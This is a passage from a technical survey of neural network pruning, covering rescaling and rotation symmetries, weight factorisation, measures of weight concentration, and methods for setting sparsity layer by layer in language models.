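*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Randomly rescaling the neurons changed which weights magnitude pruning removed, and the pruned network's accuracy dropped sharply. The paper proposes a score that rescaling cannot change. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products for all paths that contain the weight being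 scored. In the one-neuron example, the score for $w$ is 6 in every row. Without the random rescaling, pruning between 10 and 80 per cent of the weights by magnitude or by the path score gave the same accuracy after retraining, so ordinary training had evidently not left the scales uneven enough to make magnitude pruning less accurate.

Gradient descent is also slow to exploit the symmetry. If the task loss is $\tfrac12(wv-6)^2$ and $\lambda$ is small, training keeps $wv$ close to 6 while $w$ falls at the rate

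$$\lambda\,\frac{w^2}{w^2+v^2}.$$

The rate at which $w$ shrinks is about $0.31\lambda$ at the start but only $0.00004\lambda$ when $w$ reaches 0.2. Going from 2 to 0.2 takes about 130 times as long as going from 2 to 1. A short penalty phase would therefore shift magnitude only moderately.

### Why a small norm need not mean little information

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, trace the use of norms as a measure of importance to linear regression. In regression, a large coefficient indicates an informative variable only if all the variables are on the same scale. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller. In a deep network, the scale of each layer's inputs is not fixed, and training can change it.

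Their first example is a deep linear network in which an L1 penalty covers every second layer:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_{2n}\cdots W_2W_1x - y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W_{2i}\rVert_1 .$$

Dividing the weights of the penalised layers by some $\alpha > 1$ and multiplying those of the other layers by $\alpha$ lowers the penalty without setting any weight to zero. The training objective therefore has no minimum, because repeating the rescaling always lowers it further. Ye and colleagues add that gradient descent explores such changes inefficiently, so the outcome may depend on when training stops.

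Batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, makes filter norms even less informative. For each channel (the output of one filter), it subtracts the mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. The division cancels the filter's scale, so a penalty can shrink the filter almost indefinitely without any other weight having to grow to compensate.

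As a remedy, Ye and colleagues penalise the gains instead of the filters. Each gain multiplies a variable with a standard deviation of 1, which makes gains easier to compare across layers. They apply the soft threshold after each training step, so some gains reach exactly zero. A channel with zero gain outputs the same constant for every image, so they fold that constant into the next layer and delete the channel. This leaves the network's output unchanged unless the convolution pads the edges of the image.

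They also use rescaling to speed up the pruning of pretrained models. Before applying the penalty, they multiply the gains by a factor such as 0.01 and divide the next layer's weights by the same factor. The gains then start closer to zero, so the soft threshold removes them sooner. After pruning, they reverse the scaling. Pruning ResNet-101 this way took 5 to 10 epochs, followed by a few more of fine-tuning. The network shrank from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million, and its error on ImageNet rose from 23.6 to 25.4 per cent.

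Penalising gains does not remove the symmetry, because a gain and its offset can shrink while the next layer's weights for that channel grow to compensate. Khetan and Karnin (2020) also point out in *PruneNet* that if batch normalisation follows the next layer too, all the gains and offsets in a layer can shrink together with no compensating change elsewhere.

Their own method closes both routes. They rescale each channel's outgoing weights to a norm of 1 and move the removed scale into the gain. Then they freeze the convolution weights, fix the means and standard deviations used in normalisation, and penalise the gains. With ResNet-50's computation cut by a factor of 3.47, ImageNet error rose by 2.28 points, compared with 3.10 when they removed the same share of channels from every layer. However, the frozen convolutions can't compensate during the penalty phase, so most real transfer has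 to wait until the final fine-tuning.

### Where a transformer has the same freedom

A transformer has at least four such pairs. In each row below, making both changes leaves the model's output the same for any positive $c$.

| Pair | Multiply by $c$ | Divide by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation gain and the matrices after it | The gain of one coordinate | That coordinate's row in the query, key and value matrices, or in the gate and up matrices |
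| Up and down | One neuron's column of the up matrix | The same neuron's row of the down matrix |
| Value and output | One head's columns of the value matrix | The same head's rows of the output matrix |
| Query and key | One head's columns of the query matrix | The same head's columns of the key matrix |

The gate matrix cannot exchange magnitude with the down matrix, because doubling the input to Swish does not double its output. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the other three pairs and, for the same reason, excludes older feed-forward layers that use GELU, another smooth function. In many recent models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so all the heads in such a group need the same $c$.

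A plain attention head allows more than scaling. Its scores stay the same if any invertible matrix transforms its queries and the matching inverse transforms its keys. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, reduce this freedom to a rotation and a scaling in each two-dimensional plane. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that, for 32 heads of width 128 that share 8 key heads, the degrees of freedom per layer fall from 524,288 to 1,024. Those that remain still let magnitude shift substantially between the query and key matrices.

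The whole residual stream can change scale as well. RMSNorm divides each vector by its size, so multiplying the embedding, attention output and down matrices by the same number leaves every normalised vector practically unchanged. (This assumes that the unembedding matrix is separate from the embedding matrix.)

Because of these symmetries, a penalty on part of a model can shrink the weights it covers without transferring capability elsewhere. If it covers only the up matrix, the down matrix can grow to compensate. If it covers all three feed-forward matrices, larger normalisation gains can compensate for smaller gate and up matrices, and the down matrix can shrink along with everything else that adds to the residual stream. DReSS restricts some of these rescalings by penalising matching rows and columns together.

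Existing models show only mild imbalances. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined eight public models and found that equalising the norms within each attention pair needed scale factors between 0.84 and 1.08, so the two norms in a pair differed by about 30 per cent at most. However, none of these models had been subject to a one-sided penalty. Engineers also move scale between matrices on purpose, for instance to make a model easier to store at low precision.

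A large imbalance can harm later training even if it leaves the function unchanged. Multiplying a matrix by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$, so two versions of a model with the same output can train differently. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim rescaled the pairs in a partly trained 124-million-parameter language model. Its loss barely changed at first, but after the remaining training its perplexity was 3.78 higher than that of an unscaled copy. Periodically equalising the norms brought its perplexity to within 0.02 of the copy's. A penalty that only moves magnitude could therefore make recovery training less effective.

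### What happens when the penalty covers both factors

Shrinking $w$ no longer comes free if $v$ carries a penalty too. With L2 penalties on both and the product fixed at 6, the quantity to minimise is $w^2+v^2$. The original weights of 2 and 3 give 13, while 0.2 and 30 give 900.04. Since $(w-v)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$w^2 + v^2 \;\ge\; 2|wv| = 12,$$

and the two sides are equal only when both weights are $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. After the factors have balanced, the L2 penalty on them amounts to an L1 penalty on their product. It can therefore drive the product to zero, even though an L2 penalty on a weight that acts alone never does.

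The same holds for matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied weight decay on two pairs of attention matrices, query with key and value with output. An L2 penalty on both matrices in a pair in effect penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product, which measure how strongly the product acts in each independent direction. This removes weak directions and so lowers the product's rank. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this can harm language models, and that the models did better with a separate weight-decay setting for attention. The effect depends heavily on the strength of the weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the default setting of 0.1 left the attention products of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, close to full rank.

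Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, create this situation on purpose for every weight in a network. They replace each weight $w$ by a product of $D$ trainable factors, $w = \omega_1\omega_2\cdots\omega_D$, and put an L2 penalty on the factors. At any minimum the factors of a weight all have the same magnitude, $|w|^{1/D}$, so the average of their squares is

$$\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\omega_d^2 = |w|^{2/D} .$$

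Writing each weight as a product of two factors gives an L1 penalty, and using three factors gives $|w|^{2/3}$. With three factors, a weight of 8 has a penalty of 4 and a weight of 0.001 has a penalty of 0.01. The second weight is 8,000 times smaller but its penalty is only 400 times smaller, so three factors penalize small weights relatively more than L1 does. Kolb and colleagues prove that the factored problem has the same local and global minima as the original network with the penalty $|w|^{2/D}$, where $D$ is the number of factors. After training, they multiply the factors together to restore the original architecture.

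Splitting each weight into factors lets ordinary gradient descent reach sparse solutions. The gradient of the L2 penalty on each factor shrinks with the factor, so the weight does not keep crossing zero as it does under a direct L1 penalty. On a small clothing-image classifier, a plain L1 penalty followed by magnitude pruning needed twice as many weights as the two-factor version to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and three times as many as the three-factor version.

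The table shows how many times smaller Kolb and colleagues could make several image classifiers while staying within five percentage points of the full network's accuracy:

| Network and data | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 37 |
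| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

A ratio of 573 means that fewer than 0.2 per cent of the weights remain. The advantage almost disappears on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of these datasets for the networks. Five points is also a generous allowance. The method needs a special initialisation and a large learning rate, and using more than four factors brought no further gain. The method removes only single weights, but *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) extends it to groups by multiplying each group by one or more trainable scalars.

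### Rotating a model before pruning it

Unlike scaling, rotation can change how many weights a function needs. Take $y = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, where the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. Deleting either weight causes a substantial error. If the coordinates rotate so that the first axis points along $(3, 4)$, the same function becomes $y = 5x_1'$. The weight on $x_2'$ is zero, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

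Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DenoiseRotator*, look for rotations that have this effect in a language model. They give each weight an importance score, such as the square of its Wanda score, and divide by the total for its row or column to get shares $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1. Training then adjusts the rotations to minimise the entropy of the shares, summed over all rows and columns:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij} .$$

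Entropy is high when importance is spread evenly and zero when a single weight has all of it. In the example above, the shares change from 0.36 and 0.64 to 1 and 0, and the entropy falls from 0.65 to 0. A real model cannot reach zero, because each rotation applies to thousands of rows in several matrices at once.

The unpruned model's function survives because every rotation $R$ comes with its inverse $R^\top$. If a matrix $W$ acts on an input $x$, then

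$$Wx = (WR)(R^\top x) .$$

One rotation acts on the residual stream in each layer, and another between the value and output matrices. Rotations preserve length, so an RMSNorm without gains gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. Gu and colleagues therefore first merge the gains into the matrices that follow, the exchange in the first row of the transformer table. They then train the rotations while keeping the original weights frozen.

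They also argue that rotation leaves a layer's total importance the same. This is only approximately true when the rotation acts on a matrix's inputs, because the importance scores ignore correlations between those inputs. For example, if the weights are 1 and 0 and the inputs are uncorrelated with squared norms of 4 and 1, the total score is 4. A 45-degree rotation lowers it to 2.5 without changing the output.

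The gains are nonetheless large, and Gu and colleagues did no recovery training. These are their perplexities on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-3-8B, which starts at 6.14:

| Sparsity | Method | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wanda | 9.86 | 7.82 |
| 50% | SparseGPT | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| 2:4 | Wanda | 25.19 | 11.41 |
| 2:4 | SparseGPT | 17.67 | 10.01 |

With SparseGPT and the 2:4 pattern, the rotations raised mean zero-shot accuracy on five tasks from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent, compared with 72.7 for the unpruned model. With the same pruning setup on LLaMA-3-70B, they cut the increase in perplexity from 8.1 to 3.4. Most of the benefit came in the first 100 steps of training the rotations, which lowered entropy on LLaMA-3-8B by 13 per cent and brought perplexity at 50 per cent sparsity to 7.70. Another 1,900 steps improved perplexity only slightly and lowered zero-shot accuracy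 from 70.5 to 69.6 per cent.

The method rotates the residual stream differently in each layer, so the model needs an extra matrix between layers. In LLaMA-3-8B, these matrices add about half a billion parameters, or 6.7 per cent, and reduce the speed-up provided by 2:4 sparsity from 1.33× to 1.24×.

Magnitude pruning gives the clearest evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. Removing half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from 6.85 to 198.88, but only to 9.27 when the weights were rotated first. Before pruning, the rotated and original models compute the same function. The choice of coordinates therefore partly determines how much of a model's capability depends on its largest weights.

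### Telling transfer from rescaling

Ablating whole components avoids this problem. Rescaling or rotating a head's weights can change the coordinates of the residual stream but not what the head adds to it, so removing the head has the same effect on the model's predictions. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim confirmed this for rescaling by rescaling the attention pairs in 66 layers of text classifiers and ranking the heads before and after. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave the same top three in all 66 cases, while ranking them by the size of their gradients typically kept only one of the top three.

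The gradient rankings led to pruned models with very different accuracy. For one sentiment classifier, Kim took two versions that made identical predictions and used each version's ranking to choose 22 heads to remove. The two choices differed in only four heads, but accuracy after pruning was 50.92 per cent with one and 94.84 per cent with the other.

Ablation also distinguishes the one-neuron example from the two-weight model of the previous section. In both, the penalised weight shrinks and the free weight grows. The table gives the task loss before and after deleting the penalised weight, without retraining.

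| Model | Weights (penalised, free) | Loss intact | Loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, before the penalty | 2, 3 | 0 | 18 |
| One neuron, after | 0.2, 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Two inputs with overlap 0.8, before | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two inputs with overlap 0.8, weak penalty | 0.5, 1.4 | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| Two inputs with overlap 0.8, strong penalty | 0, 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two unrelated inputs, strong penalty | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

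Only the model with overlapping inputs shows transfer, because its free weight does better alone after the penalty than it did before. The comparison needs the loss after deletion, not just the increase that deletion causes. In the last row, deleting the penalised weight causes no increase, but only because the model could already no longer do that part of the task.

A shift in magnitude therefore counts as transfer only if the unpenalised parameters, tested without the penalised ones, perform the task better than they did in the original model. In a real network, the result can depend on the ablation method. A channel closed by Ye and colleagues' method still passes on a constant, and setting it to zero can reduce performance even though the channel carries no information about the input. Replacing a component's output with its average preserves that constant, so any drop in performance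 is not caused by losing it.

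## Measuring weight magnitude layer by layer

Many pruning papers describe layers by statistics of their weights, which are much quicker to obtain than ablation results. Some papers also use these statistics to decide how much to remove from each layer. Each statistic reflects only some changes in the weights.

### Size, spread and concentration

For a matrix of $n$ weights, the simplest measures are the sum of absolute values, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, and their mean, $\lVert w\rVert_1/n$. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert w\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum w^2}$, depends more on the large entries. The standard deviation of the signed weights adds little to the Frobenius norm because weights usually average close to zero, which makes it about $\lVert w\rVert_2/\sqrt n$. The standard deviation of the absolute values is more informative because it measures how unequal the magnitudes are. A quantile, such as the median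 or the 99th percentile, is the magnitude below which a given share of the weights lie.

A concentration index measures how much of the total magnitude a few weights hold. Two common ones are

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt n - \lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt n - 1}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,|w|_{(i)}}{n\,\lVert w\rVert_1},$$

where $|w|_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest magnitude. Both are 0 when all magnitudes are equal. When only one weight is nonzero, the Hoyer index is 1 and the Gini index is $(n-1)/n$. (This Hoyer index is a rescaled form of the quantity $H$ behind Yun and colleagues' penalty, and it rises with concentration where $H$ falls.)

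The table compares two lists of eight magnitudes with the same mean. List A is 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, and list B is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 6.0.

| Measure | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.88 | 6.07 |
| Hoyer index | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Gini index | 0.11 | 0.70 |

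Lists A and B have the same sum and mean, but deleting the seven smallest weights would remove most of A's total magnitude and only a quarter of B's. B's median would stay at 0.25 even if its largest weight grew from 6 to 60. B's Frobenius norm depends almost entirely on that weight, and deleting the other seven would lower it only from 6.07 to 6.00. Halving every weight leaves both concentration indices unchanged, so they cannot detect a penalty that shrinks a whole matrix evenly.

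*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six criteria. The Gini index meets all of them, and the Hoyer index fails only one, that duplicating a list should not change its score. The Hoyer index is 1 for the list (1, 0) but 0.59 for (1, 0, 1, 0), while the Gini index is 0.5 for both. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) uses the Hoyer index instead because it is faster to compute on large data, where duplication changes the score only slightly. The 2023 paper's formula sums the entries directly, which assumes they all have the same sign. Weights can be positive or negative, so the sum should use their absolute values.

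Matrix size also affects the comparison. In LLaMA-7B, each attention matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and each feed-forward matrix has 4,096 × 11,008. If all had the same mean magnitude, the summed magnitude of a feed-forward matrix would be 2.7 times that of an attention matrix, and its Frobenius norm would be 1.6 times as large. A layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward ones, so attention weights would need about twice the mean magnitude of feed-forward weights to match their total.

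### The heavy-tail exponent

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, use a measure that depends on how a matrix acts as a whole. They compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the singular values of $W$, and fit a power law to the largest ones:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})}.$$

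The eigenvalues are in ascending order, and $k$ is the number in the tail. A lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, with a few eigenvalues far above the rest. For a tail that starts at 1, $\alpha$ is 1.72 if the eigenvalues are 2, 4 and 8, and 4.03 if they are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6.

The theory behind this measure is partly empirical. A matrix of independent random numbers has a compact spectrum, and training produces correlations among the weights that stretch it. Lu and colleagues therefore take a low exponent as a sign that a layer is well trained. They average the exponents of the matrices in each transformer block (what the preceding sections call a layer) and turn the averages $q_i$ into sparsities with a linear rule:

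$$s_i = \eta\left[s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{q_i - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}\right].$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how much sparsity may differ between blocks, and $\eta$ scales the result to the target sparsity. With the paper's setting for LLaMA-7B, a target of 70 per cent gives block sparsities from roughly 56 to 84 per cent.

They tried several statistics in the same rule. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text at 70 per cent sparsity, compared with 5.68 unpruned:

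| Statistic that sets each block's sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| Squared largest singular value | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| Stable rank (the first square divided by the second) | 41.24 | 24.91 |
| Heavy-tail exponent | 23.86 | 18.54 |

The exponent gives the best result, but it cannot measure how much a penalty has shrunk a matrix. Doubling every weight multiplies every eigenvalue by four, so the ratios in the formula and the exponent stay the same. Rotating the inputs does not change the exponent either, but the rotation from (3, 4) to (5, 0) in the previous section lowers the sum of absolute values from 7 to 5 and raises the Hoyer index from 0.03 to 1.

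The exponent also depends on a matrix's shape. For a square random matrix, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4 when divided by the matrix's width and the variance of its weights. With LLaMA-7B's feed-forward dimensions, dividing by the longer side gives a range of only 0.15 to 2.59. A rectangular matrix can therefore appear less well trained than a square one just because of its shape. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pooling their eigenvalues. With Wanda at 70 per cent sparsity, this lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 24.30 to 22.61. With SparseGPT at 80 per cent, perplexity fell from 96.02 to 79.42 with blocks 2,000 wide, but most of the gain disappeared with blocks 500 wide.

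### Comparing a model before and after a penalty

To see how a penalty has moved magnitude, engineers can divide the sum of absolute values after it by the sum before:

$$r = \frac{\sum |w_{\text{after}}|}{\sum |w_{\text{before}}|}.$$

DReSS reports this ratio for parts of a model. Each matrix serves as its own baseline, so the ratio does not require comparing matrices of different kinds. For a single matrix, means give the same ratio as sums because the number of weights cancels, unless the second mean covers only the weights that survive pruning.

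The choice also matters when one figure covers several matrices. Suppose an attention matrix and a feed-forward matrix in LLaMA-7B start with equal mean magnitudes, and a penalty brings their ratios to 1.10 and 0.50. The average of the two ratios is 0.80. Summing the magnitudes across both matrices before taking the ratio gives 0.66, because the feed-forward matrix is larger. Reporting the two ratios separately avoids this choice and shows that the attention matrix's mean magnitude rose, which neither combined figure shows.

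Normalisation gains can change the result more. If a penalty halves the weights in a matrix while the gains before it double, the raw ratio is 0.5, but folding each gain into the weights it multiplies, in both versions of the model, gives a ratio of 1. Adding the gains to the sum would not help because there are so few of them. Folding does not correct for other rescaling pairs, such as a neuron's up and down weights. If the up weights halve and the down weights double, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their product of 1 shows that the scale has only moved between matrices.

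A ratio of 0.5 between a layer's L1 norms after and before training with the penalty can mean that every weight has halved or that half the weights have gone to zero. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), the results would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The ratio of Frobenius norms is 0.50 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so reporting both ratios distinguishes the two cases. The comparison also needs a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps without the penalty, because further training and ordinary weight decay change magnitudes too.

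### Do layers with larger weights matter more?

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, measured the mean and standard deviation of weight magnitudes in LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and TinyLLaMA. They report that the mean falls with depth in all three models, least steeply in TinyLLaMA, and that both statistics are higher in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward ones. They infer from this that layers with higher values affect performance more and need gentler pruning. However, when discussing the same LLaMA-7B plot, they say that the early layers have lower means, so the direction of the depth trend is uncertain.

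Matrix size may explain part of the difference in weight magnitude between attention and feed-forward matrices. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues found in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) that training an image classifier made the average squared weight in each layer roughly inversely proportional to the number of weights in that layer. If the same held for LLaMA-7B, a typical feed-forward weight would be about 40 per cent smaller than a typical attention weight, regardless of how much each kind of matrix contributed to performance.

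Pruning one layer at a time tests the inference more directly. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, using LLaMA2-7B, which has the same layer design as LLaMA-7B. They averaged the loss of accuracy over seven zero-shot tests. Magnitude pruning caused a loss of 0.38 points in the first layer and 6.03 in the last. With Wanda, the losses were 0.18 and 2.15. If mean magnitude does fall with depth, this is the opposite of what the inference predicts. However, two of the seven tests account for about three-fifths of the 6.03-point loss, and the perplexity results formed a rough U shape, with layers at both ends sensitive to pruning.

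*AlphaPruning* tests the inference that larger weights mean greater importance, without relying on the depth trend. It removes more weights from blocks with larger values of a chosen statistic. If the inference were right, using the Frobenius norm this way should do worse than uniform pruning, but with Wanda it lowered perplexity from the uniform 85.77 to 59.82. Using the largest singular value instead raised perplexity to 246.84. A large norm is evidently not a reliable sign that a block can lose either more weights or fewer. Sun, Yu and colleagues' pruning results cannot settle this, because they set each layer's sparsity by its Shapley value, not its norm.

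### How one threshold can empty a layer

Pruning by comparing magnitudes across layers can also remove every weight in a layer. Suppose layer A has ten weights with magnitudes from 0.01 to 0.10, and layer B has ten from 0.11 to 0.20. Removing the smaller half of all twenty weights deletes every weight in A and none in B. If B receives its input only through A, the network's output no longer depends on its input. Removing the smaller half of each layer's weights instead would keep those from 0.06 to 0.10 in A and from 0.16 to 0.20 in B.

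As with single neurons, rescaling can change which layer is pruned. If a ReLU separates layers A and B, and A's weights are multiplied by 20 while B's are divided by 20, pruning at the same threshold removes all of B instead.

Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse, which happens when a method removes every weight in one layer while it could still remove weights elsewhere. A network with $N$ weights in $L$ layers could in principle shrink by a factor of $N/L$ without losing a layer, by keeping one weight in each. That factor is 10 in this example, but a single magnitude threshold removes all of A's weights as soon as the network shrinks by a factor of 2.

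They studied image classifiers pruned before training, and found that the scoring method determined which layer emptied first:

- Random pruning removes the same share of every layer, so the layer with the fewest weights runs out first.
- Magnitude pruning empties the widest layers, because standard initialisation gives wider layers smaller weights.
- Methods that multiply each weight by its gradient remove most from the layer with the most weights.

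The last pattern follows from the rescaling symmetry. For a neuron $v\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$, a one per cent change in $w$ changes the output as much as a one per cent change in $v$, so both weights have the same score, weight times gradient. Tanaka and colleagues prove that, in a simple ReLU network without biases, these scores have the same total in every layer. The average score in a layer of 10,000 weights is therefore a hundredth of that in a layer of 100.

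SynFlow ranks the weights of all layers together, but removes them in many small rounds and recalculates the scores each time. As a layer loses weights, the same total score is divided among fewer of them, so their scores rise and they are less likely to be removed in later rounds. This provably prevents layer collapse as long as all scores are positive.

A single threshold across layers has also performed very badly in trained language models. When Lu and colleagues applied one to Wanda's scores in LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 3,134 at 20 per cent sparsity, compared with 5.82 when every layer lost the same share of weights. For LLaMA2-7B at 70 per cent sparsity, Gao and colleagues obtained 5,016 with a single threshold and 80.4 with equal shares, and attribute the failure to excessive pruning of some layers. In a transformer, the residual stream still carries information past an emptied block,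 so the output is not cut off from the input as it is in the two-layer example, but the damage is still severe. Wanda's scores also include the size of each layer's inputs, so the failure does not come from weight magnitude alone.

### Setting sparsity from outliers and sensitivity

Most recent methods first set a sparsity for each block, then rank weights only within each matrix. This prevents collapse because no block can lose more weights than its sparsity allows. The methods differ mainly in how they determine which blocks can lose more weights.

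OWL, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives lower sparsity to blocks with a higher share of outliers, using a linear rule like that of *AlphaPruning*. According to Gao and colleagues, a weight is an outlier if its Wanda score is more than five times the average in its matrix. OWL therefore measures a kind of concentration in the products of weights and inputs, rather than in the weights alone.

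*PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) uses only the inputs to set each layer's sparsity. It takes the 99th percentile of the absolute activations in each layer and standardises it across layers. Layers with higher values are meant to lose fewer weights, and no layer's sparsity may differ from the target by more than five percentage points. (The printed formula adds the adjustment instead of subtracting it, which would prune those layers more.) Using the mean activation instead gave a perplexity of 13.78, worse than the 12.92 from uniform pruning.

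Gao and colleagues pruned single layers of LLaMA2-7B by magnitude to 70 per cent sparsity, which raised perplexity by between 0.09 and 5.41, depending on the layer. How much pruning a layer can tolerate also depends partly on the method used to choose its weights. They report a reversal rate of 21 per cent for this model, where a reversal means that one layer is more sensitive than another under magnitude pruning but less sensitive under Wanda.

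Maximum Redundancy Pruning sets each block's sparsity by pruning in steps, rather than directly from the measured sensitivities. It begins with moderate uniform pruning, finds the block with the lowest share of outliers, removes more weights from it and recounts the outliers. It repeats this until the whole model reaches the target sparsity. Each recount follows actual pruning, so the final sparsities differ between Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning. When LLaMA2-7B was pruned with Wanda, its perplexity was 23.54 with sparsities derived from Wanda and 26.84 with sparsities derived from magnitude pruning.

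These are their perplexities at 70 per cent sparsity, without recovery training:

| Model | Score within matrices | Uniform | OWL | Maximum Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Wanda | 80.40 | 30.47 | 23.54 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Wanda | 121.92 | 90.45 | 63.13 |
| OPT-6.7B | Wanda | 162.92 | 40.22 | 34.06 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SparseGPT | 27.52 | 20.51 | 19.19 |
| OPT-6.7B | SparseGPT | 20.45 | 22.48 | 20.83 |

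Sun, Yu and colleagues measure a layer's contribution by removing whole layers. They use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which here is a layer's average contribution to all the groups of layers it could join. A group's value is the reciprocal of the model's perplexity when only those layers are active. An exact calculation for 32 layers would require testing over four billion groups, so they test only about 500 by varying a few neighbouring layers at a time and leaving the rest in place. They then prune layers with higher Shapley values less, keeping each layer's sparsity within a band around the target.

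This ablation-based method lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity at 70 per cent sparsity from 70.84 to 34.95 with Wanda, and from 18.42 to 15.10 with SparseGPT. Ablation gives it a firmer basis than weight statistics would. But removing a whole layer differs from removing 70 per cent of its weights, and a layer the model needs may still contain many weights that can be removed.

### Where uneven allocation does not help

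The large gains occur at high sparsity, where uniform pruning has already damaged the model badly. At 50 per cent sparsity with Wanda, *AlphaPruning* lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.18, and Maximum Redundancy Pruning lowered LLaMA2-7B's from 6.92 to 6.81. Some allocations increased perplexity at this sparsity. OWL raised LLaMA2-7B's from 16.03 to 17.72 with magnitude pruning, and allocation by Shapley value raised OPT-2.7B's from 12.06 to 12.98 with SparseGPT.

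Jamshidi and Shvets show how quickly large differences between layers can become harmful. These are their results for LLaMA-2-7B with an average sparsity of 50 per cent:

| Range of layer sparsities | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 50% in every layer | 12.92 |
| 45–55% | 10.96 |
| 40–60% | 12.37 |
| 35–65% | 18.92 |
| 30–70% | 31.58 |
| 12–88% | 67.21 |

They suggest that a heavily pruned layer becomes a bottleneck that gentler pruning elsewhere cannot make up for. All but the first two rows come from single runs. The uniform result is also concerning, because Gao and colleagues obtained 6.92 with the same model, sparsity and pruning method. Even the improved figure of 10.96 is much worse than that, so part of the gain may come from fixing a problem specific to this set-up.

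On newer models, the same method made almost no difference. Perplexity went from 10.48 to 10.45 for LLaMA-3-8B and stayed at 6.31 for Mistral-7B. Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that longer training or changes to attention may have made the layers more equally important, but they did not test this. Their main comparison also covers only 50 per cent sparsity, where most methods gain little even on older models. At 70 per cent, *AlphaPruning* lowered perplexity by 34 per cent for Mistral-7B (from 60.08 to 39.39) and 20 per cent for LLaMA-3 (from 126.57 to 101.73), compared with 72 per cent for the original LLaMA-7B. Newer models therefore seem to benefit less, but they still benefit. Even the lowered perplexities, however, are too high for the pruned models to be of much use.

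A rule that does not measure the layers can match or beat more elaborate ones. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) increases sparsity by the same amount from each layer to the next, on the grounds that errors in early layers affect all later ones. With 32 layers, a target of 70 per cent and steps of one percentage point, sparsity rises from 54.5 per cent in the first layer to 85.5 per cent in the last. On LLaMA2-7B at 70 per cent sparsity with Wanda, this rule gave a perplexity of 22.16, compared with 30.38 for OWL and 28.87 for *AlphaPruning*.

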